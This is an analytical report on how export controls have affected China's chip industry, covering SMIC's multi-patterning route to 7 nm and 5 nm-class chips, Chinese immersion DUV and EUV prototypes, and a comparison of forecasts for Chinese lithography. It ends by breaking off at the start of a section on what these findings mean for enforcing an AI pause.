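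The Netherlands has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019. Most Chinese companies could still buy nearly everything else until October 2022, when the US imposed countrywide restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate because many of the machines come from there. The three governments reached an informal agreement in January 2023, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres that argues for tighter controls. Japan and the Netherlands then issued their own rules. The Dutch did not extend theirs to a wider range of immersion DUV machines until September 2024, which by the report's count gave Chinese chipmakers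 two years to stockpile.

By late 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's second-most powerful AI chip, the H200, but was tightening the rules on renting chips abroad. Beijing was urging companies to avoid American chips unless they had no alternative, according to CSIS. Chinese factories could still lawfully import many immersion DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would end those sales to five leading Chinese chip companies and stop foreign engineers from servicing the companies' existing machines. It had not become law by that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

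### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. It made them with immersion DUV machines and a technique called multi-patterning.

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so their half-pitch limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

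The names of chip generations no longer match any real dimension. The closest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nanometres apart, which is a half-pitch of 20. That is too fine for an immersion machine to print in one go, so chipmakers split the pattern in two:

1. Coat the wafer with a hard protective layer and then with photoresist.
2. Expose every second line through a mask, wash away the exposed resist, and etch those lines into the hard layer.
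3. Strip off the old resist, apply a fresh coat and put the wafer back in the lithography machine.
4. Expose the remaining lines through a second mask, so that they fall in the gaps between the first ones, and etch them too.
5. Etch the combined pattern into the material underneath.

The second exposure has to line up precisely with the first. If the lines and gaps are each meant to be 20 nanometres wide and the second set of lines lands 5 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25 nanometres, and the chip may short-circuit or run slowly. ASML's best immersion machines keep this error to about 2.5 nanometres.

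Another version avoids some of the alignment problem. Engineers print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line. Two walls of film remain where there was one line, and they act as the mask for the next etch. Doing this twice turns one line into four. Huawei has filed patents on this fourfold method, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The method needs extra exposures to cut away unwanted pieces of line. It also moves much of the work from lithography machines to etching machines and machines that deposit films, the two kinds of tool that China makes best.

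Multi-patterning lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because every extra step can spoil the wafer. Suppose a chip has twelve critical layers and each pass leaves 98% of chips undamaged. One pass per layer would leave 78% of the chips working, but three would leave only 48%.

Repeating lithography steps also takes up machine time. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that Chinese factories have to do the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. Doing twelve steps four times each raises the total by 45%, from 80 exposures to 116. They estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. An increase of more than 45% is plausible because factories print many of the easier layers on simpler machines and TSMC prints some of the hardest on EUV machines.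 Each extra exposure also requires another round of coating, etching, cleaning and inspection.

### How far SMIC is behind TSMC

TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips with immersion machines, so SMIC was following a proven method. SMIC's latest process, which it used for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip in late 2025, is roughly in the 5 nm class. TSMC and Samsung use EUV for chips in that class.

| Generation | TSMC's first volume production | SMIC's first production | Lag in years |
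|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | 4 |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |

SMIC's lag behind TSMC in first production was about the same before and after the main controls. The last row of the table slightly understates the lag, because TSMC's 5 nm process fits more transistors into the same area. The table also leaves out cost. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working chip from SMIC costs nearly six times as much at a 20% yield.

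The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). In May 2026, Bloomberg's reporters estimated that the Huawei–SMIC partnership was about five years behind TSMC overall. TSMC had started making 2 nm chips by then, so SMIC has at least two more generations to get through, and its lack of EUV should be a bigger handicap with each one.

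### AI chips and memory

Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025, but most contained dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC. Fedasiuk and Torres describe these dies as a stockpile from before the sanctions took effect, but Huawei seems to have obtained at least some of them indirectly after TSMC's open sales to it ended in 2020. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI chip, and TSMC then halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

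Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and more of them have to come from Chinese factories as its stock of TSMC-made dies runs out. Each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. If the 2025 figure also counts finished chips of this kind, meeting the target would mostly replace TSMC's share and add little to the total.

SMIC probably has enough lithography machines to make 1.6 million working dies a year of the size that Huawei uses. A wafer has room for about 80 of these dies. If only 20% of them work, SMIC would need 100,000 wafers and, at 116 exposures each, 11.6 million exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that one of ASML's immersion machines can make at most about 2.4 million exposures a year. Five machines running without a break could therefore make enough dies, though a real factory might need ten. China has several hundred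 of these machines, but most of them are used to make other chips.

Yet China still produces only 1–2% as much as the US-led chip supply chain, according to the same report, which names memory and packaging as the other two bottlenecks. Each AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to its processor to hold the results of calculations, according to MERICS, a German think tank on China. The US restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. China's two large memory companies, YMTC and CXMT, sell ordinary memory in quantity, but high-bandwidth memory is much harder to make. Both companies also depend on ASML's machines. They have reportedly bought enough to keep expanding for the next few years, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*.

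Huawei is no longer the only sizeable Chinese supplier of AI chips. CSIS says Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own chips, which it compares to the weakened H20 that Nvidia designed for China. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, although the US and Chinese governments have both pushed that share up by keeping Nvidia out.

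### Etching and deposition tools

Chinese companies have made much more progress with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography. Domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. Their share was above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in measuring equipment and 18% in lithography, where most of their tools were for older chips or for packaging.

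Naura, the largest of these companies, had become the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was 27 billion yuan, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. It reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm production line.

China's etching and deposition companies are approaching competitive scale for older chips. Their performance at the leading edge is less clear, and CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect sales for older generations. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a software company called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for mergers.

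The 35% figure may also overstate how quickly buyers switched to Chinese equipment. Chinese factories spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024, when many were stockpiling foreign machines, and then cut back in 2025. A factory that buys its foreign machines a year early will show a higher share of Chinese equipment in the next year's purchases, even if its choice of suppliers has not changed.

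### Home-made immersion machines

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company, has begun mass-producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to a single unnamed source in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Two state shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with seven billion yuan. It has since absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). The technology news site The Information reported earlier that the company planned to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

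Five machines hardly amount to mass production. Reuters' source added that they still need testing and remain far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a factory needs machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of new ones cannot yet demonstrate.

Later reports differ slightly on the numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July, though Reuters had described delivery as still to come a day earlier. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The 12 may include the five, since Aishengna has taken in people from Yuliangsheng.

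Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, based on the 129 that ASML sold worldwide and China's 70% share of sales. Even at 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need four and a half years to make that many.

The number of machines may matter less than their speed and accuracy. If ten of ASML's machines could print all the dies Huawei wants in 2026, 20 Chinese machines running at half the speed could too, provided they aligned repeated exposures accurately enough. The Chinese makers have published no figures for speed or alignment. Their machine reportedly prints 28 nm chips in single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared its design to that of a machine ASML released in 2008. SMIC has been testing one since September 2025, and in September 2026 was still trying it on less complex chips while engineers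 refined it.

Some of the most difficult parts of China's lithography machines are foreign. The Yuliangsheng machine reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably come from the second-hand market. Some of the prototypes also use foreign light sources. According to Tom's Hardware, late deliveries of Japanese components limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines need (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

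In November 2026 SMEE showed new machines and said that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese and that they were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If these are immersion machines, China has solved much of the parts problem very quickly. But they may be the older, dry type, since the most advanced machine SMEE was known to be shipping in 2025 was a dry one for 90 nm chips. The 90% figure would also overstate China's independence if the remaining components included the lens.

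SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023 that no factory had put to use by the summer of 2026, although the company said in March 2026 that customers were in the last stage of testing it. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the Korea Herald that years after an earlier Chinese machine was announced, he had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

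### The EUV prototype

Scientists built China's EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, Reuters reported in December 2025. By the following summer, it had still not exposed a wafer or made a working chip, according to Tom's Hardware. The former ASML engineers on the project worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme. Earlier in 2025, ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to get this far, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

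The prototype shows that Chinese engineers can produce the light, which is the first problem. They also need enough of it, because a dim source makes the machine slow. ASML's production machines use sources of about 600 watts, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source with mostly Chinese components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light then has to bounce off a series of almost perfect mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb it.

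Langdao Silex promises a commercial source in three to five years. Experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade, and suggested the announcements were partly meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

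The levels of capability differ widely across the industry:

| Product | Level in late 2026 | Main foreign content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips | Repeat production | ASML machines, photoresist |
| AI chips | Repeat production | The same, plus stockpiled TSMC dies |
| Etching and deposition tools | Near competitive scale for older chips | Some components |
| Immersion DUV machines | First small batch, in testing | Lenses, light sources, other parts |
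| EUV machines | Short of a demonstration | Parts from old ASML machines |

### The case that denial drove the progress

Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry, and spent heavily on one, long before anyone denied it chips, but the industry lacked customers. According to CSIS, the government pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and tools, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. State programmes from 2014 and 2015 have channelled an estimated $150 billion into the industry, yet until 2021 domestic suppliers had only about 10–15% of the equipment market. Their share rose to 35% by 2025, after the export controls, a change that seven years of funding alone had not produced.

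This is probably because the controls changed the risks buyers faced. In 2018, a factory manager who chose a Chinese etching machine risked a lower yield for little gain. By 2023, choosing an American machine meant risking the loss of spare parts and visits from engineers. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were often still growing, but would have been much higher if Chinese customers had not been designing American tools out of their production lines.

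New customers also give toolmakers the experience they need to improve. A lithography company cannot find most of the faults in its machine until a factory runs wafers through it, and no factory wants to be the first. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, argues that the restrictions push Chinese factories to work more closely with domestic suppliers, according to Techzine. Huawei brings the two together by investing in makers of lenses and light sources and getting their machines tested in SMIC's factories and its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Lin told the Financial Times the effort had needed "a central orchestrating power".

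Before 2020, Huawei could buy from TSMC, the world's best foundry, and had no reason to support a weaker one at home. Losing TSMC turned Huawei, one of China's richest and most capable technology companies, into SMIC's main customer for advanced chips and an investor in chipmaking equipment, which it had never needed to think about before. This is probably the clearest way in which denial helped the Chinese industry.

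Huawei gives a similar account of its chip design. He Tingbo, who runs its chip business, said in May 2026 that its progress in shrinking transistors had levelled off six years earlier, after the American controls took effect. Her team then tried to speed up signals within and between chips. She said that Huawei had designed and made 381 chips in this way, and that a new layout called LogicFolding would let it make chips equivalent to 1.4 nm by 2031 without EUV. TSMC plans to reach that generation in 2028. According to WinFuture, the American chip designer Qualcomm has since licensed the technique, which suggests that it has some value outside China.

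Her account calls for some caution, since Huawei gains from convincing both Beijing and Washington that the controls have failed. An analyst at the research firm IDC described the new principle mainly as a summary of existing industry trends. The first half of her account also describes harm to Huawei. If Huawei's progress stalled because it lost access to TSMC, then the controls had their intended effect on the company, and the new approach is its attempt to limit the damage.

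### The case that other causes explain it

China's programme to make its own chips began before the denial. In 2015, four years before Huawei's listing, Beijing set a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025, but it reached about 30%. Chinese capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and for most of that time foreign suppliers were free to sell China the equipment to make them. As with solar cells and electric cars, one would expect home suppliers to gain share in the later years of such a programme, when the subsidised companies have had time to learn.

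The government has also ordered buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers. Since the end of 2025, new chip factories have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Beijing had been moving in this direction since 2015, but critics of the controls can argue that it would not have issued such orders without the threat of a cut-off to justify them. Nobody knows how many it would have issued anyway.

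Imported machines explain most of China's advanced chips better than domestic invention does. TrendForce reports that Chinese companies make their best processors, including Huawei's AI chips, on ASML machines that they mostly bought before the controls or second-hand. The roughly 90 machines that arrived in 2024 alone added more to SMIC's capacity than all the lithography machines China has ever built. China's share of ASML's system sales has since fallen, from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, probably in part because Chinese customers had already filled their factories. Chinese engineers still deserve credit for what they did with the imports, since Soviet factories also got thousands of Western chipmaking machines and produced very few chips with them.

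Other kinds of leakage helped chip users more than chipmakers. Chinese companies got computing power from TSMC's dies, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented capacity in foreign data centres, but an AI model trained with that power is not evidence about the state of China's chip factories.

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed its delivery. With that machine and the help of American engineers, SMIC could probably have made 5 nm chips before 2025, with far fewer defective ones. It was four years behind TSMC before the main controls and five years behind in the latest generation. Without the controls, SMIC would have had ample money, an enormous home market and unrestricted access to the best tools, and it might well have narrowed the gap.

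### Sooner independent, later capable

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because most of the evidence for the first is about independence, while most of the evidence for the second is about capability.

The controls clearly delayed China's progress in chip capability. Huawei was selling phones with 5 nm chips from TSMC in 2020. It did not have chips of roughly that class again until late 2025, when they came from SMIC and were worse and more expensive. China has far fewer AI chips than its companies want to buy. Even CSIS, which thinks the controls are backfiring, accepts that they have held back China's production beyond 7 nm and slowed its use of large AI models.

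Whether denial made China more independent depends on the input. Huawei needed a Chinese foundry for its advanced chips only because it lost the Taiwanese one, so China very likely makes more 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips today than it would have under free trade. It very likely also makes more etching and deposition tools, because the fear of a cut-off brought in customers whom subsidies had not. The evidence is mostly timing and statements from companies with something to gain, but the mechanism is simple and several kinds of buyer behaved the same way. It also fits the study of the 2007 rule, in which Chinese firms that lost access to American goods did more research.

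It is not yet clear whether denial will give China an independent lithography industry. Denial has clearly increased China's effort, since neither Huawei's investments nor the secret laboratory in Shenzhen would make much sense if ASML could sell freely to China. But that effort has not yet produced a machine that a factory relies on. If Aishengna's machines work, China will probably have reached independence in immersion lithography years earlier than it would have without the controls. If they disappoint, as SMEE's 2023 announcement did, the controls will have delayed China with little loss of leverage.

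The mix of denial and supply since 2019 has been close to ideal for a domestic industry. Economic theory suggests that a country gains most when foreigners withhold the finished product but keep selling the tools to make it, which is roughly what happened to SMIC. Its factories would find it much harder to keep producing if foreigners stopped selling the tools too. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often done by ASML's own engineers. Chinese factories have begun to prepare for losing those engineers by hiring independent ones and buying parts on the grey market. Nobody knows how long SMIC could maintain its output that way.

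## Forecasts of Chinese lithography

Lithography is the part of chipmaking where China depends most on foreign machines, so forecasters often treat it as the main obstacle to independence in AI chips. The forecasting group AI Futures Project says domestic immersion DUV machines would let China make many more AI chips, and domestic EUV machines would let it make large numbers of better ones. EUV machines are much harder to copy. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

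A lithography machine also has to be fast enough to make chips in bulk. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou that officials say can draw lines 8 nanometres wide. It is far too slow for mass production because it draws each pattern point by point, though Chinese media presented it as a way to avoid relying on ASML. A forecast of when China will print fine patterns therefore means little for AI chips unless it also specifies speed or commercial use.

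### Dates from ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and a partner publication, The Substrate, published probably the most detailed public forecast of Chinese lithography. It predicts when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips will enter large-scale commercial use, and when Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips will. ASML is almost the only company to have brought either kind of machine into such use, so the forecast bases its dates on ASML's history, in two ways.

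The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took to take a technology from first work to commercial production, and adds that time to the year China started. The product method matches China's newest machine to an old ASML machine and adds the years between that ASML machine and commercial use.

| Machine and method | Gap in years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
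| DUV, industry, early | 30 (1988–2018) | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 27 (1991–2018) | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 8 (2007–2015) | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | 11 (2007–2018) | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 23 (1997–2020) | National industrial plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 23 (1997–2020) | Huawei's push into equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
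| EUV, product, early | 12 (2008–2020) | Prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | 14 (2006–2020) | Prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecast concludes that the mid-2030s should be the starting point for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. The two methods agree for DUV, with midpoints around 2035. For EUV, the product method gives a midpoint of 2038 and the other method gives 2041, so the late-2030s conclusion relies mostly on the product method.

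These dates depend on which events the forecaster matches. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 14 years before TSMC used immersion for commercial 7 nm production. Adding the same 14 years to 2025, when SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine, gives 2039, later than any of the DUV results in the table. AI Futures Project gets earlier dates because it judges that the Chinese machine resembles ASML's models from 2007. That judgement seems reasonable, but nobody outside the programme has measured the machine.

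### What could make China faster or slower

AI Futures Project presents its dates as a baseline and lists reasons to move them earlier or later, but does not say by how many years.

China's main advantage is already knowing what works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also learn from stolen files, dismantled DUV machines and former ASML employees. One such employee, Lin Nan, leads a team whose light source converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, according to Tom's Hardware, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

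They may even have had a complete machine to study. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, 2026). ASML responded with a list showing 314 machines running worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

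Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers needed a business case before they invested. China's national chip fund aims to spend $48 billion in its third phase and explicitly targets lithography. Chinese chipmakers might also want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML at first sold tens a year.

More capable AI could also shorten the work, which AI Futures Project calls a large source of uncertainty. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI can already help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. But engineers would still have to polish mirrors, test materials and run wafers, so AI would probably speed up some parts of the work much more than others.

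China's suppliers, however, are weaker than ASML's were. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers led the world before work on EUV began, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. One missing part can delay the whole machine. TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML and helped it find faults. SMIC has less experience at the leading edge, and its low yields make it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer.

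Chinese factories have been reluctant to use domestic machines, which was another reason to expect slow progress. That reason is weaker now that SMIC is testing one and new factories must buy half their equipment domestically.

Chinese insiders seem to expect a timeline near the early end of the DUV range. AI Futures Project cites an article by Chinese academics and chip executives that suggests goals for the five-year plan ending in 2030, including stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line. If China met those goals, large-scale commercial use at 7 nm would follow in the early 2030s.

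### Expert panels and crowds

Another approach is to combine many people's forecasts. In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, opened two questions about Chinese lithography so that RAND could compare the crowd's forecasts with those of its own analysts.

In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), forecasters collectively gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organization would do so before 1 January 2026, 13 months after the question closed. The machine had to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model, and prototypes did not count. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), forecasters gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organization would produce, before 2030, an EUV machine that could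 process 90 wafers an hour.

Both numbers look too high. The EUV forecast would require China to go from a prototype to a production machine in about five years, a step that took ASML more than a decade. RAND had also announced that it would not score the answers, so forecasters had less reason to be careful.

RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's reasoning. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups named similar factors, but the panel was slightly more accurate and put more stress on how little time China had. The summary dates the report to May 2026, when only the DUV question had come due, and one question is far too little evidence to show that panels are generally better than crowds.

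In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked seven chip industry experts when China would develop an "internationally competitive" photolithography industry. AI Futures Project criticises that phrase as vague. One expert might picture a company that sells older machines abroad, and another a rival to ASML in EUV. The survey is more useful on what holds China back. The experts rated skilled people as the most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and having machines to inspect combined. If they were right, former ASML engineers could considerably shorten the time China needs.

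### Estimates from companies and banks

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, made the most quoted forecast. According to TrendForce, he told the Dutch newspaper NRC in 2024 that the ban on EUV sales would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind. He gave the same figure in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026).

Fouquet was describing how far China lags, not predicting when it will have an EUV machine. The Chinese headline blurred this distinction by saying that China still had 10 to 15 years of catching up to do. A predicted wait would have shortened by two years between the interviews, but a lag can stay the same as long as both sides keep improving. His figure also seems too large for chips and fits the machines better, since SMIC was only about five years behind TSMC in starting 5 nm-class production.

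ASML has a commercial interest in this debate. According to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, the company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. ASML benefits if governments believe that sales do little harm because China is far behind, and that tighter controls would help China catch up.

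Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, has a similar view. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과* that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip division, called 15 years a reasonable estimate for a Chinese EUV machine but admitted that China's pace is hard to measure. ASML owns almost a quarter of the division, so his estimate is hardly independent of ASML.

Jensen Huang has the opposite interest, because Nvidia wants Washington to drop controls that he says will fail. He expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also forecast 2030, but only for fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. ASML's EUV machines arguably spent 13 years at that pre-commercial stage.

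The Swiss bank UBS has less at stake than the toolmakers. Its analysts expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years and think EUV is unlikely within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They studied patents on light sources and lasers, and judged that China was roughly where ASML stood in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. The headline of TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* understates the claim, since "this decade" ends in 2030 and the analysts' ten years run to 2036.

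Patents can overstate or understate China's progress in lithography. Chinese companies file many that never lead to a product, and a secret laboratory is unlikely to publish its best ideas.

### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm-capable immersion DUV in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038 |
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
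| RAND crowd | November 2024 | Immersion DUV at 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
| Dylan Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV, pre-commercial EUV | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 5 nm-capable EUV in large-scale commercial use | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | September 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 |
| RAND crowd | November 2024 | EUV at 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
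| Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | September 2026 | China develops its own EUV machine | About 2041 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | "Advanced" lithography machines | By 2030 |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML | 2024 and 2026 | None: the current lag in chipmaking | 10–15 years |

The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts for DUV may be compatible, though they seem to differ by several years. China could be making immersion machines in quantity for 28 nm chips by 2030 and still need several more years before factories could rely on them for 7 nm. ASML needed about six years to get from its comparable 2009 model to the 2015 model that could make 7 nm chips. The two forecasts for EUV are close.

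### The July 2026 machines as a test

In late July 2026, ASML's share price fell more than 7% in a day on news that Aishengna had begun making immersion machines. The news does not contradict AI Futures Project's forecast, then barely a month old, which was for large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. Aishengna's first few machines are for testing, while ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated the news as an embarrassment for AI Futures Project, but its title misstates the forecast, which has a range starting in 2032.

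The news is still some evidence that the forecast was too cautious. AI Futures Project expected a Chinese machine similar to ASML's 2009 model in about 2027. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it arrived about a year early, and starting the product method from 2026 gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. The late date of 2038 also looks less well supported, because it is based on SMEE's slow progress, and Aishengna has combined people from SMEE with the faster Yuliangsheng team.

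The July start is evidence against the optimistic forecasts in the RAND crowd, because it came almost seven months after their deadline and the makers had still not published the machine's speed. It is stronger evidence against the view that China could not build immersion machines at all. Patel's forecast of fully domestic DUV by 2030 is unresolved, because the Chinese machines still use foreign parts.

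Tom's Hardware suggests three future tests: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027, and a first wafer from the EUV prototype before 2028. Beijing's target for working chips from the prototype is 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to the text reposted by SemiWiki.

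### How far to trust the dates

Few forecasts of Chinese lithography have reached their target dates, and those that have were wrong in different directions. Predictions of commercial machines have tended to be too early. In March 2025 TrendForce relayed a rumour that China would begin trial production of EUV machines in the third quarter of that year and mass production in 2026, but by the summer of 2026 China's prototype had not exposed a wafer. SMEE's 28 nm machine of 2023 also failed to reach factories on time. CSIS notes that Chinese companies and local governments gain funding and recognition by announcing breakthroughs, so more such claims are likely.

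Predictions about prototypes have erred the other way, by expecting them too late. When Fouquet said in 2025 that Chinese EUV technology was many years away, the Shenzhen prototype probably already existed. Engineers can build a prototype in secret from salvaged parts, so outsiders may learn of it late. They are much less likely to miss commercial production, which takes many machines, factories and suppliers.

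The agreement on a date around 2040 for EUV is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these forecasts rely on the history of one company, ASML. Canon and Nikon also worked on EUV but did not succeed, so ASML's history can indicate how long success takes but not how likely it is. China might never build a competitive EUV machine, or it might beat ASML's pace because it is copying a known design. But copying can also be slow, as India took twenty years to build a rocket engine modelled on a Russian one.

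Commercial EUV production before 2030 is very unlikely, and the RAND crowd's 45% estimate was probably several times too high. Production by the mid-2030s is possible, especially if AI speeds up the engineering, but the late 2030s or early 2040s seem more likely if China succeeds at all. The early to mid-2030s is a reasonable estimate for 7 nm-capable immersion machines, with a real chance of an earlier date if the first Aishengna machines work well.

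Even an accurate date for commercial use would not show when China could match its rivals' output. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. If it then delivered 80 a year, it would ship another 800 by the end of 2037, the earliest year in AI Futures Project's forecast range for EUV.

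## What the evidence means for an AI pause among few states

Most pause proposals rely on chips for enforcement, so a state that can make its own chips is harder to restrain. How much this matters depends on how long the pause must last and which states it must bind, and the published proposals differ widely on both.

### What the proposals assume

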